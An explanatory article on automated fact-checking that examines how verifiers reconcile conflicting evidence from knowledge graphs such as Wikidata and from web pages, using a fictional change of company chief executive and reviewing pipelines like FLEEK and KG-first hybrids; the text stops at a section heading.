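# Conflicting evidence from knowledge graphs and the web in automated fact-checking

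## Checking a claim against a knowledge graph and the web

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. Checking a claim by hand may take a journalist from under an hour to a few days, according to Thorne and Vlachos (2018) in *Automated Fact Checking*, and automation is meant to take over part of that work. Many current systems follow a pattern that researchers call retrieve-then-verify. The system first searches for evidence about the claim, then passes the claim and the evidence to a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, like the one behind ChatGPT), which returns a verdict and a written justification. The part that reads the evidence and gives the verdict is called the verifier.

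Some automated fact-checking systems draw on both a knowledge graph, which stores facts in a fixed format, and web pages found through search. The two sources often disagree. To see how, suppose someone posts the claim "Dana Reyes is the chief executive of Norvane," about a fictional person and company. Reyes took over in March 2026, so a system that checks the claim after that month should find it true.

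### From names to triples

A knowledge graph (KG) stores each fact as a triple (subject, relation, object), such as Thorne and Vlachos's example (London, capital of, UK). The subject is an entity, which has its own entry in the graph, and the object is either another entity or a plain value such as a date. The object of one triple can be the subject of another, which links the facts into a network. Wikidata, Wikipedia's volunteer-edited sister project, contains about 1.5 billion such statements, according to *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024). Its editors can add qualifiers to a statement, including the dates between which it held. *Neurosymbolic Methods for Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2024) gives the example of Douglas Adams's time at St John's College, which has a start and an end date.

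For Norvane the graph has one relevant triple, K: (Norvane, chief executive, Alan Brook), with the start date 2021 and no end date.

To check a claim against a knowledge graph, a system has to match the words of the claim to entries in the graph, a step called entity linking. Mistakes here can lead to the wrong verdict. Thorne and Vlachos point out that "Beckham played for Manchester United" is true of David Beckham but false of the American football player Odell Beckham Jr., so the verdict depends on which entry the system picks. The system that Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* uses spaCy, a standard language tool, to pick out the names in a claim, and Wikidata's own search service to match each name to an entry. It then runs two ready-made queries in SPARQL, a query language for knowledge graphs, to fetch the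 relations leading out of and into the entry. A language model ranks the results by their relevance to the claim. The system keeps the best few and may repeat the search one step further out in the graph.

The number of steps in the graph lookup depends on the claim. *FACTKG* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023), a set of 108,000 claims for testing verifiers against the graph DBpedia, separates claims that rest on a single triple from claims that need a chain of them. "AIDAstella was built by Meyer Werft" needs one triple about the ship, while "AIDAstella was built by a company in Papenburg" needs two, one from the ship to its builder and another from the builder to the town. The Norvane claim needs only one triple. The query is a triple with a gap, (Norvane, chief executive, ?), and the graph returns K.

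### From web pages to a verdict

To find web evidence, the system writes one or more search queries and collects the pages that come back. Gong and colleagues rank these pages with BM25, which scores a page by how well its words match the query, and then use a language model to discard passages irrelevant to the claim. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a collection of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Its annotators worked more like journalists, breaking each claim into an average of 2.6 questions and answering them from web pages. The search tool showed only pages from before the date of the claim, because a later page may already contain a verdict on it.

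For the Norvane claim the search returns four pages. Together with K they make up the whole of the evidence.

| Item | What it is | Date | Chief executive named |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Triple in the knowledge graph | Start date 2021, no end date | Alan Brook |
| W1 | Announcement by the company | March 2026 | Dana Reyes |
| W2 | News item rewritten from W1 | After W1 | Dana Reyes |
| W3 | News item rewritten from W1 | After W1 | Dana Reyes |
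| W4 | Profile of the company | None | Alan Brook |

The system now puts the claim, the triple and the passages into one prompt. The language model must determine the stance of the triple and of each passage (whether it supports the claim, refutes it or does neither) and then combine the stances into a verdict. The verifier is a function F(c, G, W) = (v, j), where c is the claim, G the evidence from the graph, W the evidence from the web, v the verdict and j the justification.

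Evidence matters a good deal to accuracy. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares several systems on 500 AVeriTeC claims. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave the right verdict for 53.2% of them without evidence. InFact, which gave the same model a store of web articles to draw on, reached 72.4%. Fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, and 61% of these 500 were false, so always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate than GPT-4o without evidence.

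### The four verdicts

AVeriTeC has four verdicts, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues define them for their annotators as follows, with the names slightly simplified here.

- **Supported**: the evidence bears the claim out.
- **Refuted**: the evidence contradicts the claim.
- **Not enough information**: the evidence leaves some part of the claim neither supported nor refuted, or shows that no suitable evidence exists.
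- **Conflicting evidence**: the claim misleads without being plainly false, either because the evidence points both ways or because the claim leaves out important context.

The last of these covers claims on which sources disagree, but also some claims that no source disputes. For example, "Alice has never lost an election" belongs there if Alice has only ever run unopposed. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), which reports on a competition that used the same data, gives a shorter rule for the people who judged the entries: a claim is conflicting if it has both supporting and refuting evidence. Taken literally, that rule would make the verdict on the Norvane claim "conflicting evidence". The correct verdict is "supported", because Brook's name is probably just out of date.

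People do not always agree on these labels either. When a second team re-annotated 100 of the claims, the agreement score was 0.619, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only 6% to 8% of the claims in each part of the collection have conflicting evidence as their verdict, so a system can get all of them wrong and still have good accuracy. Some researchers therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each class, which gives rare and common verdicts equal weight.

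### Facts missing from the graph

If the graph held nothing about Norvane's chief executive, a verifier could not conclude that the claim is false. Knowledge graphs work under the open-world assumption, so a statement missing from the graph may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) puts it as "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". For example, even if a graph contains 500 Bob Dylan songs, a verifier cannot use it to rule out that Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu unless it lists another composer.

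The closed-world assumption treats any fact missing from a database as false. This works for a company's list of its own employees, but it fails badly for a general knowledge graph, because nobody can store every fact before knowing which claims will need checking. Kim and colleagues could restrict FACTKG to two verdicts, supported and refuted, because they built its claims from the graph's own triples. Gong and colleagues object that a graph isn't guaranteed to contain the evidence needed to check real claims.

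Under a strict open-world assumption, however, a verifier could never use most graphs to refute a claim, because they record only what is true and have no triples of the form "X is not the chief executive of Y". Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, discuss a compromise called the partial completeness assumption. If the graph gives at least one object for a subject and a relation, the verifier assumes that it gives them all. This is safe for relations that permit only one value, such as place of birth, but unsafe for others. Their sample entry for Marie Curie lists her Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French citizenship, so a verifier following this rule would wrongly refute the claim that she was a French citizen.

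K counts against the Norvane claim only if Norvane has one chief executive at a time and Brook still holds the post. The lack of a triple for Reyes in the graph is not enough. The first condition is plausible, though some companies have two chief executives. The second is false because Brook no longer holds the post, but the graph has no later triple showing this.

Missing evidence can still count against a claim when the subject should be well documented. Under the AVeriTeC guidelines, annotators may refute "Shakira is Canadian" because so much is known about the singer that a Canadian connection would have surfaced. But they should choose "not enough information" for the claim that Kenya's Covid-19 curfew was its first nationwide curfew since independence, because an earlier one might not be recorded online.

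### What each source is good for

A knowledge graph is attractive because its facts are exact and easy to inspect. Each triple has one meaning, and Kim and colleagues argue that the reasoning behind a verdict is clearer when the evidence is triples rather than extracts from text. Gong and colleagues treat facts from the graph as more precise than those from the web, which they use to extend the graph's facts. But a small portion of the data in any large graph is wrong, whether people or programs entered it.

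The larger weaknesses of knowledge graphs are gaps and delay. Khorshidi, Nikfarjam and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia with Wikidata in their paper on *ODKE+*, a system that Apple uses to keep a knowledge graph up to date. They found that facts appeared on Wikipedia 69 days earlier on average. With that delay, a change of chief executive that appeared on Wikipedia in mid-March would appear on Wikidata in late May. Properties they found were often out of date include population, net worth and unmarried partner. Like the holder of a post, all three change while the entity stays the same.

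The web covers far more than a knowledge graph and reflects new information sooner. Gong and colleagues ran their system with each source alone, on claims they had sorted into two classes, supported and refuted. On AVeriTeC claims, balanced accuracy was 63.4% with the graph and 72.4% with the web. On FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote for testing against Wikipedia, it was 72.3% with the graph and 79.6% with the web. Coverage seems to be the main reason for the difference, since even a precise source can't help check a claim if it has no information about it.

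But web pages often contradict one another. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that a quarter of open-domain questions (questions on any subject) bring back contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous. Copying makes these conflicts harder to resolve. W1, W2 and W3 look like three independent sources supporting Reyes, but the two news items only repeat the company's announcement. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) reports that language models which read retrieved text lean towards whatever evidence appears more often. The copied claim is true in the Norvane example, but the copies would have added the same weight to a hoax. A verifier therefore needs each item's provenance, meaning where and when it originated and what its author copied it from.

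### When people rely on the verdict

A citation makes a wrong verdict worse because it makes the verdict look checked. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which sources made people more confident in their answers and seemed to make the chatbot more credible. In other experiments it cites, people often did not open the links. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations checked at least one, and those who checked tended to trust the answers less.

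Checking a verifier's citation may not help when the source is stale. If the verifier refutes the Norvane claim and cites K, a reader who follows the citation will find Brook's name there.

Platforms have begun to depend on automated checks too. On X, users write Community Notes to correct or add context to posts, and a note appears publicly only after enough raters with differing perspectives have approved it. The publication Indicator, which also runs an *AI Community Notes tracker*, has reported that eight AI bots write half of the notes. According to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026), X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. The human raters are a real safeguard, but they are presumably less effective against a note whose source is authentic but out of date. Publishing a correction also doesn't reliably stop chatbots from repeating a false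 claim. The British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake images then circulating online, and more than one gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact had written about the claims.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

K and W1 cannot both be right about who runs Norvane now. This is a cross-source conflict, a case in which evidence from the graph and evidence from the web cannot both be true of the same fact. (Some disagreements disappear once the verifier has the entity, the time, the scope or the number of permitted values right, and these are only apparent conflicts.)

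Cross-source conflict belongs to a wider family. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, divide the conflicts that a language model can meet into three kinds:

- **Context-memory conflict** sets the evidence in the prompt against the model's parametric knowledge, which is what the model retains from training. A model whose training text ended in 2025 could have learned only of Brook, and W1 contradicts that.
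- **Intra-memory conflict** needs no evidence at all. The model gives different answers to the same question when the wording changes.
- **Inter-context conflict** is a clash between pieces of evidence in the prompt. W1 and W4 produce one without any help from the graph, since one page names Reyes and the other Brook.

The clash between K and W1 is also inter-context, but the verifier can't compare a triple with a web page like for like, as it can two web pages. Web pages offer the same sorts of clue, such as a publisher, a date and the surrounding text. A triple has no surrounding text, and its dates describe when the fact held, which may be years from when an editor last looked at it. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, found that earlier research had dealt mostly with conflicts between evidence and memory, or with artificial conflicts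 inside a single type of source, and had largely overlooked conflicts between graphs and text. The term "cross-source" does not yet have a settled meaning. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to a clash between an AI agent's stored memories and its written procedures, with no knowledge graph involved.

Several of these conflicts can arise over one claim, and they can interact. A model trained before March 2026 would favour Brook, as K does, because both date from before the change. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* also found that models prefer evidence that matches their memory. In the Norvane case, that preference would bias the verifier towards K, even though the model's agreement with K adds no independent evidence.

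## Telling a real contradiction from an apparent one

Before a system weighs a triple against a web page, it has to rule out a merely apparent conflict. Five checks cover the usual causes of apparent conflicts, and they work best in a fixed order because later checks depend on earlier ones. For example, comparing the dates of two facts about a person is useful only if both facts are about the same person.

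### Five checks, in order

The system should first check that the triple and the page are about the same entity. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for facts in Wikipedia that other Wikipedia articles contradict. One of their examples is a Jonathan Browning born in 1859. Another article is about his father, also named Jonathan Browning, an American gunmaker born in 1805. Even the context seems to match, because both men belong to the family behind the Browning Arms Company. Every system that Semnani and colleagues tested often confused people or things that shared a name.

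The next check is whether both sources state the same relation. A nomination for an award is different from a win, and "Alice believes the Earth is flat" does not contradict "Bob believes the Earth is round", though Semnani and colleagues' system sometimes flagged such pairs. A relation can also have a narrower meaning than its label suggests. *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers* (Falquet and Aljalbout, 2026) cites a Wikidata statement that gives a place called Řepka 13 houses in 1980, counting only the permanently inhabited ones. A web page that counts every house could give a higher number and still be right.

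The facts must also hold at the same time. The actor George C. Scott and Colleen Dewhurst married in 1960 and divorced in 1965, so a page from 1962 that calls them married and a page from 1966 that calls them divorced are both correct. Falquet and Aljalbout propose a test for whether two statements apply at the same time, which they use when drawing inferences from Wikidata. It works equally well for conflicts. If one fact holds from a₁ to b₁ and the other from a₂ to b₂, the periods overlap when the later start comes no later than the earlier end:

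max(a₁, a₂) ≤ min(b₁, b₂)

A missing start date typically counts as minus infinity and a missing end date as plus infinity. But a statement with no dates is ambiguous. The fact may be unable to change, like the location of the 1969 Woodstock festival. It may have held for as long as the subject has existed, like the Eiffel Tower's three floors. Or it may hold only at present, like the 900-metre thickness of the Aletsch Glacier.

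Two sources can also describe the same fact at different levels of detail. If a graph gives Brooklyn as someone's place of birth and a web page gives New York City, both are right, because Brooklyn is part of New York. The verifier can confirm this by following the triples that place the district inside the city. Rounding can also make consistent numbers look contradictory, and how much of it to allow is a matter of judgement. One Wikipedia article gives the 2023 value of New York's 5-cent subway fare of 1904 as $2, and another gives it as $1.70. Semnani and colleagues consider this difference too small to establish a contradiction, since the $2 figure may be rounded.

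The last check is whether the relation allows several values. Wikidata's *Help:Ranking* uses the example of Barack Obama, who has two children. A triple that names Malia as his child does not contradict a page that names Sasha. This check has to follow the others because the permitted number of values often depends on time or place. A company has many chief executives over its history but usually only one at a time. A film can have a different release date in each country, and a query in the Wikidata Query Service Tutorial's *Statements with Qualifiers* returns 32 publication dates for nine Star Wars films.

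If a difference remains after all five checks, it is a real contradiction, and at least one source is wrong. For instance, Wikipedia's article on Oscar Niemeyer gives the architect Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but the article on Costa gives a birth date in February 1902, which makes him 34. If the information for a check is missing, the verifier should record the check as incomplete, not as passed or failed.

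### What Wikidata stores besides the triple

Most of these checks need more than a subject, a relation and an object. Wikidata has room for the rest. Falquet and Aljalbout write a full statement as

(s, p, v)[q₁: v₁, …, qₙ: vₙ]

where s is the subject, p the relation, v the value, and each q a qualifier with a value of its own. They sorted the 300 most important qualifiers by what they do to the statement:

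- **Context** qualifiers limit where, when or to what part the statement applies. IBM's German website is the company's official site only for Germany, and Jean-Baptiste Lepaute is the creator of the work *Dance of Time* only as regards its clock.
- **Uncertainty** qualifiers mark a value as approximate, hypothetical or disputed. The founding date of Rome has the qualifier "circa".
- **Structural** qualifiers supply a missing piece of the value. A boiling point means little without the pressure.
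- **Additional** qualifiers, such as Jimmy Carter's number in the sequence of presidents, can go without changing the meaning.

A pipeline can therefore safely discard only the additional qualifiers. It also has to tell similar qualifiers apart. Plato's date of birth, for example, has an "earliest date" of 428 BCE and a "latest date" of 427 BCE. These express doubt about the date, not the start and end of a period in which the statement was true.

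In January 2025, only about 20% of Wikidata's statements had any qualifier, and context qualifiers made up less than 10% of all qualifier uses. A verifier that checks a statement's qualifiers for a date will therefore often not find one.

References record where a triple came from. Most Wikidata statements have at least one, according to *Handling Wikidata Qualifiers in Reasoning* (2023). A reference can show, for example, that an editor copied the triple from the same web page that seems to confirm it.

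Editors can also rank statements that share a subject and a relation as preferred, normal (the default) or deprecated. In *Sort statements (within property group) at least by rank*, a thread on Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's developers track their work, an editor describes adding a new mayor of Washington, D.C. The editor marked the new mayor as preferred and set the old one back to normal.

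Many pipelines miss all of this because they read a simpler version of the data that Wikidata also publishes. Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues explain in *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records* that a claim editors present as fact has both a full statement and a plain triple, which links the subject directly to the value. Wikidata creates plain triples only for the best-ranked statements, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Determine if there are consistently used top ranked Wikidata statements* defines as those with the highest rank in their group, excluding deprecated ones.

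A pipeline that keeps only bare triples can go wrong in several ways. Because the editor marked Washington's new mayor as preferred, the plain triples name only the new mayor and don't support a true claim about the old mayor's time in office. If nobody had marked the new mayor as preferred, the graph would give two plain triples without dates and seem to contradict itself. A pipeline that makes its own triples from the full statements and ignores rank does worse, because it restores errors that editors had already deprecated.

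Ranks are not fully reliable either. An editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator that most new users don't notice them, and that some delete a statement when they should mark it as deprecated. Editors also seem to record too few disputes, so a triple with no sign of doubt may still be contested. Di Pasquale and colleagues found a debate over attribution for only 0.4% of the visual artworks in Wikidata, compared with 8.5% in the image collection of the RKD, a catalogue of Dutch art.

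### Turning text into triples, or triples into text

Before comparing a triple with a web page, a verifier usually puts both in the same form, by extracting triples from the page or writing the triple out as a sentence. Either conversion can create a conflict that was not in the sources.

Extraction tends to lose qualifications. Suppose a page reads "Alan Brook, who led Norvane until March, has joined a rival." If an extractor drops "until March" and produces (Norvane, chief executive, Alan Brook), the page will seem to contradict W1 even though the two agree.

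Semnani and colleagues used GPT-4o to split Wikipedia passages into short, self-contained facts, and a filter kept 1,880 that other passages seemed to contradict. Human annotators then removed the facts that did not faithfully reflect their source paragraph, which left 955, so bad extraction accounted for about half of the apparent contradictions. Extraction errors are probably rarer among extracted facts in general, because the filter favoured facts that looked wrong, but those are the facts a conflict detector will report.

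Writing triples out as sentences can change their meaning. *Bridging Structure and Semantics* (Cui, 2026) describes GenVer, which generates a sentence for each triple and then uses both to classify the triple as true or false. Its accuracy was between 88.6% and 91.5% on four test sets built from the Freebase graph, but some of the sentences were badly wrong. Given a triple about an Academy Award nomination for the film *Lincoln*, GenVer produced "Lincoln won the Academy Award for Best Picture", which is false. If a verifier compared that sentence with an accurate web page, it would find a contradiction even though the triple and the page agree. GenVer also turned MC Hammer's Grammy nomination into a win, with an invented category and ceremony, and left Geoffrey Rush out of a sentence meant to be about him.

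The classifier could give a high score even when the generated sentence had lost the triple's meaning. GenVer turned a false triple about the release of *The Grudge* in Buenos Aires into a sentence about a song, and gave the triple a score of 0.9998 out of 1. Cui presents these cases as examples and did not measure how often the meaning changed. GenVer's text generator is also a small model from 2019.

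Newer models do better but still omit some triples. In *MAGIC*, Lee, Lee and Kim (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write paragraphs from groups of triples and kept only those in which a second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found no error. When people inspected 167 paragraphs, 95.2% contained the triple that mattered for the test, but only 82.0% contained every triple in the group.

For turning a single triple into a sentence, a fixed template is safer than free generation, as long as the template's author chooses the tense carefully. The graph's entry for Alan Brook has no end date, so "Alan Brook is the chief executive of Norvane" would assert that he holds the post today, which the entry doesn't establish. "The graph lists Alan Brook as chief executive from 2021, with no end date" avoids this by reporting only what the entry contains.

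### Detecting conflicts automatically

A program can find possible conflicts between triples with little computation by looking for overlaps. *HVM-GraphRAG* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this while building a graph from a long document. For each new fact, it collects the facts that share its subject and relation, its subject and object, or just its subject. A language model then checks each group for real contradictions, because facts can overlap without contradicting one another.

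Natural language inference (NLI) is an older method for comparing passages of text. An NLI model takes two passages and estimates how likely it is that one entails the other, contradicts it or does neither. The system then needs a rule for when to report a conflict. A strict rule requires contradiction to be the most likely of the three, while a looser one requires only that it be more likely than entailment. The alternative is to ask a general language model whether the two passages conflict.

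In *ECON*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on artificial evidence. They took questions with known answers, had a language model invent other answers, and generated a passage supporting each answer. Two passages counted as a conflict only if they supported different answers. The researchers reported precision (the share of reported conflicts that are real) and recall (the share of real conflicts that the detector reports).

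The typical detector missed conflicts but raised few false alarms. On short passages GPT-4 had a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 65.6%, so it missed about a third of the conflicts. The weaker Mixtral 8x7B had a precision of 99.1% and a recall of 22.9%. For the larger natural language inference (NLI) model, switching from the strict rule to the looser one raised recall from 71.9% to 91.9% but lowered precision from 96.8% to 86.0%. The smaller NLI model's recall under the looser rule fell from 82.3% on sentences to 54.8% on paragraphs.

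Conflicts were harder to detect when fewer facts clashed. In a second experiment, each passage contained four facts. GPT-4 detected 97.1% of the conflicts when three of the facts clashed, but only 70.6% when one did. This matters for fact-checking because a web page may have only one sentence that bears on the claim.

The high precision is weak evidence that detectors can tell real contradictions from apparent ones. Both items in every non-conflicting pair supported the same answer, so no detector had to recognise that two different answers can both be right. Some of the test's own labels wrongly marked such answers as conflicting. In a sample of 200 pairs, 92% of the labels matched the majority view of human annotators, and the main cause of error was ambiguous questions. A question such as "Who was the president of the United States?" has many correct answers, depending on the date.

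MAGIC tests harder conflicts. Lee and colleagues took small groups of connected triples from Wikidata and had a language model alter them to create contradictions. They then turned the original and altered versions into paragraphs, which gave 1,080 pairs. Some conflicts are one-hop, meaning that a single triple contradicts another. Others are multi-hop and emerge only from a chain. One paragraph places the Staroye Kryukovo district in Moscow, for example, while the other places it in Odintsovo and adds that Odintsovo borders Moscow. The models had to say whether there was a conflict and then point to the sentences responsible. These are the results for pairs with one conflict:

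| Model | One-hop, detected | Multi-hop, detected | One-hop, located | Multi-hop, located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 70.7% | 78.9% | 54.7% |
| o1 | 87.0% | 36.0% | 86.5% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.8% | 41.0% | 48.1% | 33.7% |
| Average of five models | 70.9% | 46.1% | 63.0% | 32.7% |

In a small trial on MAGIC as a whole, three people detected 92.5% of the conflicts and located 83.3%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably miss fewer conflicts. The models also did much better when asked to list each conflict, with its reason and the two sentences involved, than when asked for a yes or no.

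MAGIC cannot measure false alarms because every pair is supposed to contain a conflict, so a program that always answered "conflict" would get a perfect detection score. Some of the labels are also doubtful. In one pair, the 8th Duke of Beaufort works in London in one paragraph and dies in Stoke Gifford, outside London, in the other. Both can be true, and the relation check would have caught this. Lee and colleagues attribute o1's low multi-hop score to caution in ambiguous cases, but caution is correct in a case like this one.

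The work of Semnani and colleagues is the best guide to false alarms because they studied conflicts that arose naturally. Their system, CLAIRE, searches Wikipedia for evidence against a fact. It can also look up how similarly named entities differ and get explanations of technical terms. Of 700 randomly chosen facts, it flagged 44, and people confirmed 23 as inconsistent. That is 3.3% of the sample, and the true share is probably higher because CLAIRE misses some conflicts.

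The other 21 flags were false alarms. CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the facts that people had not confirmed as inconsistent, but real contradictions were so rare that these errors made up nearly half of all flags. A verifier that compares every triple with every retrieved page will face the same problem. Besides shared names, the causes of CLAIRE's false alarms included rounding, translated titles and facts with no date. The five checks are meant to catch most of these.

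The researchers also built a test set in which about a third of the facts were inconsistent. The best system had an AUROC of 75.1%, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen inconsistent fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen consistent one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. CLAIRE was more useful as an aid to people. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with it than with their usual tools.

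None of the three studies compares a triple directly with a web page. ECON has no structured evidence, MAGIC turns both sides into text, and Semnani and colleagues used only Wikipedia. The three studies' error rates therefore leave out some mistakes that a system using both sources can make, such as linking a name to the wrong entry in the graph. The ConflictQA benchmark, by contrast, compares graph evidence with text.

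### Checking the Norvane evidence

In the Norvane case, W1, W2 and W3 agree with one another, as do K and W4. The important comparisons are between W1, which names Reyes, and the two items that name Brook.

| Check | K against W1 | W4 against W1 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Same company | Same company |
| Relation | Chief executive in both | Chief executive in both |
| Time | From 2021, no end date; from March 2026 | No date; from March 2026 |
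| Level of detail | Whole company in both | Whole company in both |
| Values allowed | One at a time | One at a time |

K and W1 differ because they describe different periods, but the overlap test alone would not show this. Nobody has entered an end date for Brook, so a program that treats the missing date as infinity would take K to cover 2021 onwards. That overlaps with W1, which covers March 2026 onwards, and the program would report a real contradiction. Since Norvane has one chief executive at a time, Reyes's arrival ended Brook's term, and the verifier can close K's period at March 2026.

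With an end date added, K correctly records the years from 2021 to March 2026, and it would support the claim that Brook was chief executive in 2023. A system that had discarded the start date could not use K this way.

W4 is undated. Its content matches the period before March 2026, and an archived copy from before then would show that the profile predates the change. Without such a copy, the verifier can only mark W4 as probably out of date and use the scoring rule to set its weight.

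Setting an end date for K is also correct only if W1 is genuine. A hoax announcing a new chief executive would pass the same five checks, and the verifier would then mark a triple as outdated when it was still true.

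## Which source to consult first, and how to combine the two

A verifier needs both K and W1 to run the five checks, but many systems consult the knowledge graph first and search the web only when the graph does not settle the claim. This design, called the KG-first pipeline, is attractive because graph facts are precise and skipping web searches saves time and money. However, an out-of-date graph can appear to settle a claim when it does not.

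### FLEEK and the single supporting item

An early example is *FLEEK* (Fatahi Bayat, Qian and colleagues, 2023), a tool developed largely at Apple. It breaks a text into triples and turns each triple into a question whose answer should be the triple's object. The Norvane claim becomes "Who is the chief executive of Norvane?" FLEEK sends the question to a knowledge graph and to a web search engine, which returns a handful of passages with a short answer highlighted in each. A language model then compares each answer with the claim.

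FLEEK always fetches the web answers, but whether they count depends on the graph:

- If the graph gives exactly one answer, that answer decides alone. The fact is "strongly supported" if the answer matches and "questionable" if it does not.
- If the graph gives no answer or a list, the web answers count too. One supporting item is enough for "likely supported", and the fact is "questionable" only if nothing supports it.

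For Norvane the graph returns one answer, Alan Brook, so the true claim about Reyes comes out as "questionable" even though three of the retrieved pages support it. The false claim that Brook still runs the company would be "strongly supported", FLEEK's highest label. FLEEK also suggests corrections by writing a retrieved value into the sentence, as when it changes Taylor Swift's age from 30 to 33. Here it could offer to replace Reyes with Brook, which would make the sentence false.

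The first rule treats a single answer in the graph as a sign that the relation permits only one value. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say this is usually so, but the inference fails where the graph is incomplete. As with the partial completeness assumption, a graph that omits Marie Curie's French citizenship would count against the true claim that she held it, and under this rule web evidence cannot correct the error.

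The second rule has the opposite fault. Suppose the graph had no chief executive for Norvane. W1 would make the claim about Reyes "likely supported", which is right. But W4 would do the same for the claim that Brook is chief executive, so FLEEK would accept two claims that cannot both be true. This is because FLEEK sorts evidence only into "supporting" and "not supporting". It treats a page that names a different chief executive the same as an irrelevant page, and neither has any effect once another item supports the claim.

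Reading more pages makes the second fault worse. If each page had a 10% chance of wrongly supporting a false claim, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one of five pages would support it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. This number is only an illustration, because real pages copy one another. But the risk still tends to rise with the number of pages under any rule that accepts a claim on one supporting page and ignores contradictions.

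In FLEEK's favour, users can click on a fact to see the evidence behind its label, so an attentive reader may notice a conflict that the label does not show. Nobody knows how often that would happen. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested the tool on 50 answers from GPT-3 and 50 Wikipedia sentences. They put errors into the Wikipedia sentences by swapping one linked name for another of the same type, so these sentences tested how the tool handles wrong claims but not how it handles sources that disagree.

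### When the graph's verdict ends the run

Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval*, built a KG-first pipeline in which the web stage doesn't run at all unless the graph stage fails. It works like this:

1. The system links the names in the claim to entries in DBpedia and fetches the triples one step away from them.
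2. A small ranking model picks the five triples most relevant to the claim.
3. A classifier reads the claim and the triples and returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The classifier is either the language model GPT-4o mini or DeBERTa, a smaller NLI model.
4. "Supported" or "refuted" ends the run.
5. After "not enough information", a language model rewrites the claim as three to five search queries. The system collects up to 100 snippets from Google, keeps the best five, and gives them to a second classifier for the final verdict.

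The main test used 1,000 FEVER claims, each labelled supported or refuted. Here precision (P) is the share of verdicts that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of claims given the correct verdict. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only if both are high.

| Configuration | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence, GPT-4o mini | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| Graph alone, GPT-4o mini | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
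| Web alone, GPT-4o mini | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| Graph then web, GPT-4o mini for both | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |
| Graph with GPT-4o mini, then web with DeBERTa | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.927 |
| Graph with DeBERTa, then web with GPT-4o mini | 0.883 | 0.853 | 0.859 |
| Graph then web, GPT-4.1 mini for both | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

The graph alone is precise but leaves many claims undecided, which the web helps decide. But with GPT-4o mini throughout, adding the graph to the web raises F1 by less than a point. The best result, 0.931, comes from a stronger model that has no web-only result for comparison.

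In the row with DeBERTa at the graph stage, F1 is 0.859, five points below that of the web alone, although the web stage uses the same model in both. Stopping early lowered the score because the web stage never received the claims that the graph stage got wrong, so it could not correct them.

With a language model and DeBERTa as the two classifiers, the pipeline searched the web for about 23% of the test claims. In a run of 1,000 claims, it would therefore decide roughly 770 without web evidence that could reveal a wrong triple. At the graph stage's precision of 0.944, about 43 of those 770 verdicts would be wrong. The pipeline's overall recall of 0.926 implies about 74 errors per 1,000 claims, so more than half of its errors may have been in claims that it never searched for. This is a rough estimate, and some of the 43 errors would come from the model misreading correct triples.

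The pipeline also cannot detect conflicts between sources for the other 230 claims, even though it consults both. The second classifier reads the snippets without the triples, so no step compares the two kinds of evidence.

The outcome for the Norvane claim depends on one line of the graph-stage prompt, which allows "refuted" only if a triple contains a negation or a clear contradiction. Its sample triple is "Bob → is not an exponent of → Doom metal". K contains no negation, so a model that followed the sample closely would answer "not enough information" and the search would go ahead. But graphs record few negations, so a fallback rate of only 23% suggests that the model often treated a different value as a contradiction. If it did so here, the pipeline would return "refuted", cite K, and never retrieve the company's announcement.

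If the search did go ahead, the prompt at the web stage would require the model to choose "supported" if any snippet affirms the claim and "refuted" if any snippet contradicts it, with no other answer allowed. W1 affirms the Norvane claim and W4 contradicts it, so the two instructions would conflict. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot properly handle claims that lack evidence. When they put such claims back into the FEVER test, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 70.2%.

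FEVER is also an easy test of handling conflicting evidence, because DBpedia's facts and FEVER's labels both come from Wikipedia. DBpedia is probably wrong more often on claims about last week's news.

### When an agent decides whether to search

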